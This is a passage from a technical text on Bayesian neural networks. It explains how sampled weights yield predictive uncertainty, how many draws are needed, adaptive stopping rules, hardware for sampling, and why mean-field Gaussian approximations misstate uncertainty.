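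The spread of the weights is therefore no substitute for the spread of the outputs. This is also true for a learned Gaussian, where training moves a weight back towards the prior if it hardly affects the predictions. An engineer who finds a large average σ across a network might wrongly conclude that its predictions are uncertain, when most of the large values belong to weights that have little effect on the predictions. The scores in this section avoid this problem because they compare only outputs.

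Rügamer counts the leftover variance in the weights as epistemic uncertainty, and it matters to procedures that use the weights directly. In continual learning, for example, a network learns tasks one after another and protects the weights that mattered for earlier ones. Redundant units distorted the estimates of which weights were important, so the procedure restricted later learning too much, and correcting for the redundancy helped. But someone who needs only predictions can treat two settings of the weights that compute the same function as the same model.

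### Spread and the probability of error

The spread of the outputs measures how much the predictions vary when the weights are sampled from q(w). It is not the probability that the prediction is wrong.

The scan with an average output of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.035. The model's estimated chance of error is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, and the standard deviation measures how much that estimate varies across the four networks. If all four had given exactly 0.90, the standard deviation would be zero, but the estimated chance of error would still be 0.10.

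A low spread can come from the architecture alone. In the network y = wx, every draw of w gives an output of 0 at x = 0. The spread there is zero even if the training set contains no example near x = 0 and the true value is 5.

Disagreement can still help find errors, as Wieczorek and colleagues showed with their selector. Gillis and Trappenberg list selective prediction, or declining to answer, among the standard uses of mutual information. But a score that leaves out the aleatoric part can't detect errors caused by random outcomes, and neither part detects a wrong answer that every network gives with confidence.

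Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested how well uncertainty scores predict whether a language model's answers are correct. They estimated the variance of the output from its sensitivity to small changes in the weights, assuming that every weight is equally uncertain. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. On TruthfulQA, whose questions often have plausible false answers, a score that combined the aleatoric and epistemic parts reached 0.63. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the epistemic score did little better than chance.

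Some of that failure may come from the crude assumption about the weights, since the estimates matched careful sampling only moderately well on some of the small test problems. The result is still what one would expect if a model has firmly memorised a wrong fact, because small changes to its weights then leave the answer unchanged and the spread low.

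## How many networks to draw

The averaged prediction and the spread are both computed from S draws, so a second set from the same q(w) gives slightly different values. More draws reduce this Monte Carlo error, but each requires another run of the network. *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig, 2022) gives 10 to 30 as the usual number, and the image-classification benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100. The most probable class often stops changing after a few dozen draws, while a probability accurate to two decimal places can take a thousand or more.

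### Spread and standard error

In the parcel example, the variance among the networks' predictions was 0.10, which is a standard deviation of 0.32 days. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of S draws and the average over all of q(w):

standard error = standard deviation / √S

The standard error of the mean prediction is 0.14 days with five draws and would be 0.014 with 500. The standard deviation would still be about 0.32 days with 500 draws, because it measures how much the networks under q(w) differ from each other. The standard error is therefore not a measure of the model's uncertainty, since drawing more networks can make it as small as you like.

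If a class receives a share v of the hard votes from S sampled networks, the standard error of that share is √(v(1 − v)/S), which is largest when v is one half. The soft vote usually has a smaller error because most networks output a value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the outputs of the one-weight classifier at x = 4 have a standard deviation of about 0.30.

| S | Standard error, vote share near one half | Standard error, soft vote at x = 4 |
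|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

Each additional decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many draws. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a very large network needs no more draws than a small one if their outputs vary equally.

The formula understates the uncertainty when the vote is unanimous. If all 30 networks predict the same class, the estimated standard error is zero. But even if 9.5% of the networks under q(w) predicted another class, 30 draws would still be unanimous about one time in twenty.

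The measured spread also has an error. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) proves that the variance of the sampled outputs converges to a fixed value as S grows, with a typical error proportional to 1/√S. The paper studies networks with randomly switched activation functions, but the proof requires only independent draws and bounded outputs, and class probabilities from networks drawn from q(w) meet both conditions. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the error in the standard deviation is typically about 24% at S = 10, 13% at S = 30 and 7% at S = 100.

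### Why mutual information comes out too low

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the single networks. Estimates of it from a few draws are too low on average. The estimated mean entropy of the networks is right on average for any number of draws S, so the bias comes from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

Let p̄ be the average under q(w) and p̄_S the average of S draws. Sometimes p̄_S is closer to an even split than p̄, and sometimes it is further away. Entropy is concave, so the losses outweigh the gains. For small spreads, a second-order expansion gives, in nats,

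E[H(p̄_S)] ≈ H(p̄) − ½ Σ_k Var(p̄_S,k) / p̄_k

The variance of an average of S independent draws is Var(p_k)/S, so the subtracted term is 1/S times ½ Σ_k Var(p_k)/p̄_k. That sum is the small-spread formula for the mutual information itself, which Jain and Bates obtained from the same kind of expansion. Therefore

E[MI_S] ≈ MI − MI/S = ((S − 1)/S) · MI

On average, two draws give half of the true value, five give 80%, and 30 give 97%.

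The bias can be much larger if a few networks disagree strongly with the rest. Suppose 99% of the networks under q(w) assign probability 1 to one class and the other 1% assign probability 1 to another. The mutual information is 0.081 bits. In 90% of sets of ten draws, no network comes from the 1%, so the estimate is zero. The average estimate over many such sets is 0.046 bits, which is 57% of the true value, compared with the 90% that the formula gives.

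The ceiling of log S also lowers the estimate of epistemic uncertainty when there are many classes. With 30 draws the ceiling is 4.9 bits, but with 1,000 classes the entropy of the prediction can reach almost 10 bits. Christensen and colleagues found a limit on the epistemic share of confident predictions, but it applies only if the aleatoric part is below 1/S bits, which is 0.1 bits with ten draws and 0.01 with 100.

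The entropy of the hard votes has a similar bias. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), a paper on entropy estimators, estimates it as about (m − 1)/(2S) nats, where m is the number of possible outcomes. With ten votes and ten classes, the formula gives 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits, but it is only a rough guide when S is this small.

Christensen and colleagues correct the estimate with the jackknife, a method that recomputes it with each network left out in turn:

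corrected MI = S · MI_S − (S − 1) · (average MI with one network left out)

The correction raises the estimate from 0.010 to 0.014 bits for the scan with four outputs between 0.85 and 0.95. It gives 1.15 bits for the scan with outputs of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two classes. The correction is useful for averages over many inputs but can fail on a single one.

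The bias matters most when comparing scores from different numbers of networks. If five separately trained networks and 100 draws from q(w) have the same true mutual information, the five networks will appear to disagree about 19% less than the 100 draws. Ranking inputs at a fixed S is safer because most estimates are low by a similar proportion. Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share of the total uncertainty rose as they added networks, and warn that finite-sample bias affects this trend. Adding networks also made both parts of the uncertainty better at detecting images from classes the networks had not learned.

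### Experiments on the number of draws

Kristiadi and colleagues tested sampling on the simplest case, a two-class network whose logit has a known Gaussian distribution. Numerical integration gives a nearly exact average for comparison. With 100 draws, the largest error over a grid of means and standard deviations was 0.18. Errors this large are rare, since the standard error with 100 draws can't exceed 0.05. Still, the sigmoid formula with the factor π/8 was more accurate than sampling until the number of draws passed 10,000.

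One experiment compared many draws from a rough approximation with a few draws from a good one. The rough one was a Laplace approximation of the last layer's weights, and the good one was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the entire training set at each step. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Data | Method | Draws | Calibration error | Log loss |
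|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | Laplace | 10,000 | 10.5 | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 10 | 3.4 | 0.275 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 10 | 4.2 | 0.158 |

Ten draws from a better posterior approximation gave better predictions than 10,000 draws from a rough one on both datasets, clearly on the clothing images and only slightly on CIFAR-10. Once S is moderately large, improving the posterior approximation can therefore help predictions more than drawing more networks.

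Test scores usually stop improving well before S reaches the thousands. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, increased S until the results levelled off. ViT-Base, a large image classifier with distributions on only a few layers, levelled off at 50 draws in a test that went up to 100. A small regression network needed 1,000. A small classifier of clothing images needed 1,000 with a Laplace approximation and 5,000 with a learned Gaussian, though going from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered log loss only from 2.13 to 2.11. The larger model probably needed fewer draws because its outputs varied less. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) evaluated two-class models with dropout using 200 runs, and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

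The average log loss settles early because the extra loss from a finite S shrinks as 1/S, faster than the error of a single prediction. If p̄ is the average probability of the true label, expanding the logarithm gives

extra log loss ≈ Var(p) / (2S p̄²)

For the one-weight classifier at x = 4, with the positive class as the true label, using only S sampled networks adds about 0.007 to the expected loss at S = 10 and 0.0007 at S = 100. The probability shown to a user is still off by about 0.03 at S = 100, so a stable test score doesn't show that individual predictions are stable.

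Prediction intervals need more draws than average forecasts do. Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026), in *Beyond Car Sharing*, trained Bayesian networks to forecast the spare computing power of vehicles near a mobile base station, so that the station can decide which computing tasks to accept. They simulated 45 stations using taxi movements in Beijing and varied the number of draws, S, from 25 to 1,000. The accuracy of the average forecast barely changed. But for the stations with the most variable traffic, the share of true values inside the 95% intervals varied by 14.3 percentage points across stations and repeated runs at S = 25, and by only 1.9 points at S = 1,000.

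The ends of an interval depend on the few most extreme draws. With 25 draws from a predictive distribution, the range from lowest to highest contains on average 24/26, or 92%, of the distribution, so even the full range is too narrow for a 95% interval. For a bell-shaped distribution, the error in the estimated 2.5th percentile is about 2.7 times the error in the estimated mean.

The stations' decisions needed fewer draws than the intervals did. Under one of the two rules, a station accepted tasks until their total demand reached a chosen percentile of the forecast capacity, and Lobato and colleagues tested no percentile below the 10th. The median gap between the accepted tasks and the best possible choice differed by at most 0.02 percentage points between 100 draws and 1,000.

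### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed S gives an obvious photograph as many draws as a confusing one. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, propose choosing the number separately for each input. A program can't reliably do this by computing an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every draw and stopping once the interval is narrow enough. Such an interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average at one S chosen in advance, but repeated checks give the program more chances to stop when the interval misses. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%.

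Their method uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each S, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. For each possible value of the average, the program tracks the account of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value in a game that is fair if the value is correct. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The program rejects every value whose gambler has done so, and the remaining values form the interval. With several classes, the method pools the accounts so that the 5% limit covers all the classes together.

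To find the most probable class, the program works as follows.

1. Draw a weight instantiation, run the sampled network on the input and add its class probabilities to the running average.
2. Update the lower and upper bounds on the average probability of each class.
3. Tighten the bounds. The program keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far, and it uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one. If A is at least 0.5 and B is at least 0.2, C can't exceed 0.3.
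4. Stop if the lower bound of the leading class is above the upper bound of every other class.
5. If this hasn't happened after a maximum number of draws, stop anyway and mark the input as unresolved.

Denoodt and Hess give two other stopping rules with similar proven guarantees. One stops sampling when every class probability is within a chosen distance of its true average. The other stops when the bounds show whether any class reaches a chosen probability, such as the 0.6 that a program might require before it answers. An earlier rule, from 2024, stops when the estimated variance no longer changes much, but it gives no guarantee about the prediction.

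The first test of class selection used 500 simulated inputs with three classes. About two thirds were easy, with an average probability of 0.75 for the leading class. In the rest, the top two classes had probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44. The program picked the right leading class every time, but about a fifth of the inputs were still unresolved after 400 draws. Near ties need many draws because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two probabilities, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

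The second test used 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 and a trained network that classifies 79.26% of the test set correctly. Denoodt and Hess fitted a Laplace approximation to all its weights and allowed at most 200 draws. Computing the bounds takes time, so the program checked the stopping rule at only eight points, starting at 16 draws. The exact average can't be computed, so Denoodt and Hess used the class picked by a separate average of 1,000 draws as the reference.

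| Method | Draws per image | Agreement with the reference | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| Adaptive | 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 s |
| Fixed | 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| Fixed | 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 s |

Matching the adaptive rule with a fixed number of draws took 136 draws. The adaptive rule took less than half the time, even though computing the bounds used 0.055 seconds per image. It resolved 89.9% of the images, and its predictions for all of these agreed with the reference. The other 101 images took 200 draws each, which was about two fifths of all the draws.

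A prediction can agree with the reference and still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only which class has the highest average probability under the approximate posterior. If networks drawn from this posterior consistently misclassify a photograph, the rule stops early and returns the wrong class. The difference between 98.4% and 99.8% agreement is 14 photographs. On many of them the top two classes probably had almost the same average probability, so switching between them may not change the accuracy much. For someone who needs only the class, 30 draws may be good enough.

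The rule also doesn't guarantee an accurate probability. At 16 draws the standard error can be as high as 0.125, so a user who needs an accurate probability should use the rule for the whole distribution. The experiments did not evaluate that rule. Joint predictions limit the savings further because they require the same draws for all the inputs, so the input that needs the most draws determines S.

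Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, apply the same betting principle to deciding whether to keep running a Markov chain that produces new networks. They start from an ordinary trained network and compute the probability it assigns to the labels of a separate validation set. For each new network, they divide the probability it assigns to those labels by the starting network's. They multiply these ratios and stop the chain when the product reaches 100. If the chain's networks are no better on average than the starting one, the product reaches 100 at most 1% of the time.

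In one experiment, 16 chains sampled the 22 million weights of an image classifier. Each chain stopped after a single draw, and these 16 networks had a log loss of 0.755, against 0.759 for all 1,600 draws and 0.905 for the 16 starting networks. On CIFAR-10, the rule cut the number of draws by a factor of 10 to 60, but the full chains still predicted better. On a task of predicting people's income, the product never reached the threshold, so the program kept the starting networks.

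The test is very sensitive. If a new network lowers the log loss by only 0.01 per example on 1,000 validation examples, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000, and the chain stops at once. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that the product is volatile, and they don't claim to find the best number of draws. A product above 100 is evidence that the sampled networks beat the starting one, but the average may still change a lot with more draws.

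### Sharing the draws among processors

Drawing S networks requires S runs, but the runs don't depend on each other. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) divide them among several graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU holds the means and standard deviations and draws its share of the networks from a different random seed, because GPUs with the same seed would draw the same networks.

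In training tests, the time stayed almost constant when the number of draws and the number of GPUs increased together from 1 to 16. When the total was fixed at 16 draws, adding GPUs gave less than the ideal speed-up because every GPU had to load the same images. A small forecasting network became much less efficient beyond four GPUs because communication took up a growing share of the time. Prediction requires no gradient exchange, so the draws should be at least as easy to divide among GPUs.

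When several GPUs split the draws, averaging their means gives the correct overall mean if each made the same number of draws, but averaging their standard deviations does not give the overall standard deviation. If one GPU's networks output 0.99 and 0.99 and another's output 0.01 and 0.01, each GPU's standard deviation is zero, while the standard deviation over all four outputs is 0.49. Each GPU should therefore return either all its outputs or the sum of its outputs and the sum of their squares. To compute mutual information, the program likewise has to average the probabilities over all the draws before computing the entropy of that average.

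### Hardware that generates the random weights

Drawing a network takes one Gaussian random number per weight, and generating these numbers is a large part of the work on small, low-power devices. In *VIBNN*, Cai, Ren and colleagues (2018) designed a Bayesian network accelerator with its own random number generators on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. One generator counts the ones among many random bits. With 128 fair bits, the count averages 64, has a standard deviation of 5.7 and follows a nearly Gaussian curve. Only a few bits change at each step, so the circuit updates the count without adding up all the bits again. The other generator makes new Gaussian numbers by combining old ones, which uses few resources but leaves some correlation between them. The chip processed about 321,500 images per second and 52,700 per joule, with accuracy similar to that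 of the software version.

Yang, Malhotra and colleagues (2019), in *All-Spin Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed getting the randomness from magnets. A current pushes a tiny magnet into an unstable position, and heat then tips it into one of two stable states with equal probability, which gives a random bit. Eight bits make a number between 0 and 255, and adding three such numbers gives a rough Gaussian, though one that never strays more than about three standard deviations from its mean. To avoid rewriting the stored weights for each draw, the design splits the input to a unit into two sums:

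Σ_k x_k w_k = Σ_k x_k μ_k + Σ_k x_k ε_k σ_k

One array of magnetic devices stores the means of the weights and another stores their standard deviations. Random numbers multiply the inputs to the second array, so both arrays keep their contents when a new network is drawn.

In simulations with a network for handwritten digits, the design used 790 nanojoules per image for one draw, 24 times less than the FPGA. At that rate, 100 draws would take about 79 microjoules. Random number generation still used more than half of the energy. Accuracy fell from 97.51% in software to 96.98%, and to 96.74% with 10% variation between devices. Yang and colleagues did not build the complete system, and the test network is far smaller than current image classifiers.

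### One analytic pass instead of many draws

Li and colleagues timed a ViT-Base classifier on a single GPU. One ordinary run took 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 191 milliseconds using weights drawn from a Laplace approximation and 208 using weights drawn from a learned Gaussian. Their method, which passes a mean and a variance through each layer instead of drawing weights, took 4.4 milliseconds.

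The method is exact for the first layer because, with a fixed input and independent Gaussian weights, the total input to each unit is Gaussian, with the mean γ and variance δ used in local reparameterisation. After that, it needs several approximations.

Linearization replaces an activation function g with its tangent at the input's mean γ. If the input has variance δ, the output has mean g(γ) and variance g′(γ)² δ. For the unit with γ = −0.2 and δ = 0.13, the ReLU's tangent is flat, so the method gives an output of exactly 0 with no variance. But 29% of the draws make the unit's input positive, and its average output over all draws is 0.065. The error is smaller when the mean input lies several standard deviations from zero.

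In the next layer, both the weight w and the incoming activation a are uncertain. The method treats them as independent and approximates their product by a Gaussian with variance

Var(wa) = E[a]² Var(w) + Var(a) (E[w]² + Var(w))

If a and w are independent, a has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, and w has mean 0.8 and variance 0.09, then the variance of their product is 0.0225 + 0.0292 = 0.052. Tracking how the units vary together, as well as each unit's variance, took 14.7 milliseconds on ViT-Base and gave almost the same log loss, accuracy and calibration error as tracking the variances alone.

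Transformers need two more simplifications. Attention layers determine how much each part of the input influences the others, and the method computes these influences from mean values only, ignoring their uncertainty. It also treats the two branches of a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, as independent, an assumption that Li and colleagues warn could be harmful. They also use validation data to fit a factor that rescales the predicted variance.

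With a learned Gaussian on the attention layers of ViT-Base, the single pass had a lower log loss than 50 draws on all five image datasets, for example 0.451 against 0.568 on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was the same or slightly lower. Only the single pass had the fitted factor, so part of its advantage may come from that tuning. On small classifiers with a learned Gaussian, the two methods were about equal. When GPT-2 with a Laplace approximation was used to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy was 66.5% with sampling but 41.6% with the single pass.

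The single pass can get a better score without computing the average under q(w) more accurately. Kristiadi and colleagues found the same pattern with the multi-class version of the π/8 formula. On Fashion-MNIST, it had a calibration error of 3.3, against 10.5 for 10,000 draws from the same Gaussian. They explain that the formula leaves out part of the uncertainty in the network's output scores, which offsets a Gaussian that is too wide. If an engineer later improves the Gaussian, the two errors may no longer cancel.

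A single pass also produces no sampled networks, so a program that uses Thompson sampling or makes joint predictions for several inputs still has to draw weights.

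## What a learned Gaussian leaves out

Even with unlimited draws, the averaged prediction converges only to the average under the learned Gaussian q(w). That Gaussian has a single peak and treats the weights as independent, while the exact posterior of a neural network has many peaks and strong dependencies between weights. The spread of the sampled networks doesn't measure the resulting errors, because the networks are sampled from the same q(w).

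### Dependent weights and the direction of the KL divergence

Training minimises KL[q(w) || p(w | D)], which is an average over draws from q. Draws that land where the exact posterior is nearly zero add a large penalty, but regions of the posterior that q never reaches add none. If q can't match the posterior's shape, training therefore shrinks q until it fits inside the posterior.

Take a network with two weights and no hidden layer, y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. All nine training examples have the input (1, −1), with a noise variance of 1, so they measure the difference w_1 − w_2 nine times but contain no information about the sum w_1 + w_2. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix)

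Λ = [[10, −9], [−9, 10]]

Each weight has a posterior variance of 10/19, or about 0.53, and their correlation is 0.9, so if one weight is high, the other probably is too. Independent Gaussians with this variance would often draw one weight high and the other low. When the two weights are each one standard deviation from their means in opposite directions, the posterior density is about 22,000 times lower than at its peak.

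For independent Gaussians with variances s_1 and s_2, the part of the divergence that depends on the variances is

½ (10 s_1 + 10 s_2 − log s_1 − log s_2)

which is lowest at s_1 = s_2 = 0.1, less than a fifth of the true variance. Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Variational predictive resampling*, give the same rule for a Gaussian model with any number of unknowns: each fitted variance is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. The fitted means are correct.

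The table shows what this does to the variance of the network's output.

| Input | Exact posterior | Learned Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), as in training | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.2 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is the sum of the weights. The data contain no information about this sum, so its exact variance is still the prior's value of 2. The learned Gaussian gives 0.2. With 99 training examples instead of nine, it would give 0.02, and the exact variance would still be 2.

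Minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL[p(w | D) || q(w)], would give each weight its true variance but wouldn't fix the predictions. Independent weights always give the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same variance, which here would be 1.05. This method also requires averages over the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a real network.

Researchers call a distribution with independent weights a mean-field approximation and usually describe it as too narrow. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Yarin Gal's thesis, states that every variational method underestimates model uncertainty unless its family of distributions contains the true posterior. In the example, the approximation underestimates the uncertainty of the weights and of the output at (1, 1), but not of the output at (1, −1). *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang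 and Randrianarisoa, 2026) describes a similar general result by Odgers and colleagues for Bayesian linear regression. The mean-field fit overestimates the variance of predictions on inputs that resemble the training data and underestimates it in other directions.

In the Gaussian model that Battaglia and colleagues analyse, the divergence between the mean-field fit and the exact posterior approaches a positive constant as the data grow. They add that mean-field predictions are often still accurate, and cite a proof that the predictive distribution converges to the exact one under broad conditions. In the two-weight example, the predictions converge at (1, −1), the only input in the training set, but never at (1, 1). Good test scores on inputs like the training data are therefore weak evidence about the spread of predictions on other inputs.

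Battaglia and colleagues propose a way to recover the dependence between parameters that a mean-field fit ignores. Their method draws a simulated future observation from the mean-field prediction, refits the model with it, and repeats this many times. The parameter values at the end of a run count as one draw. In their tests on linear, logistic and mixed-effects regression, the correlations in these draws were much more accurate than those in the mean-field fit. But the number of simulated observations has to exceed the number of real ones, so the method would be very slow for a large network.

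### Inputs between clusters of data

Suppose an engineer calibrates a sensor between −20 and −10 degrees and between 10 and 20 degrees, and then wants a prediction at 0. Many curves fit both groups of measurements but differ in the gap, so the uncertainty should be higher there. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) proves that some mean-field networks can't express this higher uncertainty.

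Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer, ReLU activations and independent Gaussian weights. Let a and b be two inputs whose connecting line passes through the origin, and let c be a point on that line closer to the origin than both. Then

Var[f(c)] ≤ Var[f(a)] + Var[f(b)]

The same bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the sensor model has a standard deviation of 0.1 at −10 and at 10 degrees, its standard deviation at 0 can't exceed 0.14. The bound applies to every Gaussian of this kind, so changing the prior, using a better optimiser or training longer can't remove it.

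The main step of the proof fixes the first layer's weights. Each hidden unit then has a known output h_i(x), and the variance of the network's output is Σ_i Var(w_i) h_i(x)², plus a constant. Each h_i(x)² is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum. Between any two points, this variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the output weights depended on each other, the formula would also contain covariances, and negative ones could keep the variance low at the data and let it rise in between. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example with two hidden units and two data points. The position of the bend in the fitted line varies from draw to draw, so the other weights have to change with it for the line to keep passing through both points.

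Foong and colleagues checked whether the exact posterior has the uncertainty that the approximation lacks. They trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points and compared them with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the exact answer for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. The references were almost indistinguishable and had much higher variance between the clusters. The mean-field network and a dropout network were as confident between the clusters as on them, so the failure comes from the approximation, not from the model or the prior.

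With two hidden layers, the limit disappears in principle. For any continuous mean and variance functions, Foong and colleagues construct a mean-field network that approximates both as closely as desired. The last hidden layer has two units. One computes the mean and has an almost fixed output weight. The other computes the square root of the variance and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

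The proof shows that a good distribution exists, but training may not find it. In the two-cluster problem, trained mean-field networks often had a standard deviation about ten times too small between the clusters, and adding layers didn't help. Foong and colleagues then started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty, and training removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the cost function is at least partly responsible. However, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units does show higher uncertainty between clusters, on a synthetic dataset where a one-layer network shows little. This result shows that depth can help, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

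The missing uncertainty can cause errors in active learning. Foong and colleagues used 11,934 measurements from a ship's propulsion system, which form clusters. Each model started with five labelled points and then chose 50 more, each time picking the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the error on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1.

| Model | Choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
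|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, exact | By variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinitely wide network, exact | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | By variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing points by variance cut the error by a factor of three or more with exact inference, but multiplied it by six with a one-layer mean-field network. The network repeatedly picked points from the outer clusters and none from the clusters nearest the centre.

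### Very wide networks

Making a mean-field network wider can cause the opposite error, in which the spread is too large and the fit to the data disappears. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The theorem has several conditions:

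- The network is fully connected, with any number of layers, and each layer's sums are divided by the square root of its width, M, so that the prior's outputs stay finite.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and its slope is bounded. The function tanh qualifies, and so does the sigmoid apart from a constant offset.
- The task is regression with Gaussian noise of constant size.
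- The dataset stays the same while the width grows.

The proof starts from the observation that the best fit can't have a higher cost F than the prior itself. Its complexity cost therefore can't exceed the improvement in the likelihood cost, and that improvement has a limit that doesn't depend on the width. The squared means of all the weights together can add up to at most twice the complexity cost. However many weights there are, they share this fixed budget. For one hidden layer and D inputs, the resulting bound on the average output is

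|E_q[f(x)]| ≤ (2/√M) (1 + ‖x‖/√D) KL[q(w) || p(w)]

which goes to zero as M grows. With a complexity cost of 10 nats and an input for which the bracket equals 2, the bound is 4 at a width of 100 and 0.04 at a width of one million.

Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths, but they saw the effect in much narrower networks than the bounds cover. When they trained networks on two points with labels −1 and +1, the average prediction at widths above about 1,000 was within about 0.01 of zero, the prior's mean. *Uncertainty Quality* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with four-layer networks, where the independent Gaussian underfitted with 1,024 units per layer but not with 128.

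The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a ReLU network about four million units wide still learns from the data. On their other datasets, however, ReLU networks fitted worse as they got wider, sometimes without approaching the prior. The theory therefore explains the underfitting in tanh networks but is only a possible explanation for it in the ReLU networks that most engineers use.

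The usual remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number T below 1, called the temperature. This is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, which is called tempering. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked in October 2026 how fast T has to fall as the width M grows. They analysed networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, whose limit they could calculate, and used schedules of the form T = τ/M^c. In one simulated dataset, the prediction at a test input has the following limits, where τ takes its best value in the rows for c = 1/2 and c = 1.

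| Schedule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| c below 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = 1/2 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| c = 1 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| c above 1 | 2.05 | 0 |

No schedule of this form recovers both the right mean and the right variance. If T falls slowly, the mean can be right, but the variance stays at its prior value. If T falls fast enough to correct the variance, the mean becomes the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. Earlier recommendations to reduce T in proportion to 1/M correspond to c = 1, so at best they recover the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether the same trade-off holds for deeper networks and networks with activation functions.

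### One peak or several

A Gaussian has one peak, while the posterior of a neural network has many. Suppose the posterior of a single weight has two equal peaks, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of about 3.3 nats, because it puts much of its probability where the posterior has almost none. Training therefore settles on one of the two peaks, depending on the starting values.

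This omission matters only if the peaks correspond to different functions. Many peaks differ only in the order of the hidden units, so a Gaussian around any one of them gives the same predictions. Other peaks correspond to networks that fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs, and a Gaussian around one of them leaves out that disagreement.

A deep ensemble reaches several peaks by training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes such ensembles as representing only the peaks of the posterior, citing a 2019 study by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan. Each network is a single point, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around each peak. It also counts every network equally, however probable its region of the posterior is.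 A learned Gaussian covers some of the uncertainty around one peak but misses the other peaks. MultiSWAG combines the two approaches by drawing from SWAG Gaussians around several separately trained networks.

Peaks that look isolated can belong to one connected region. Izmailov and colleagues ran long Markov chains and found that one chain visited networks with very different predictions. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so they conclude that at least some of these networks lie in one connected region. On a flat slice through weight space, three draws from one chain still looked like three separate peaks. A Gaussian also fits such a region badly, because the region is curved and irregular.

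### A near-exact posterior for comparison

Those chains came from the most thorough attempt so far to find out what the exact posterior of a realistic network predicts. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior. They ran it on 512 Google TPU chips, for networks that classify images and film reviews.

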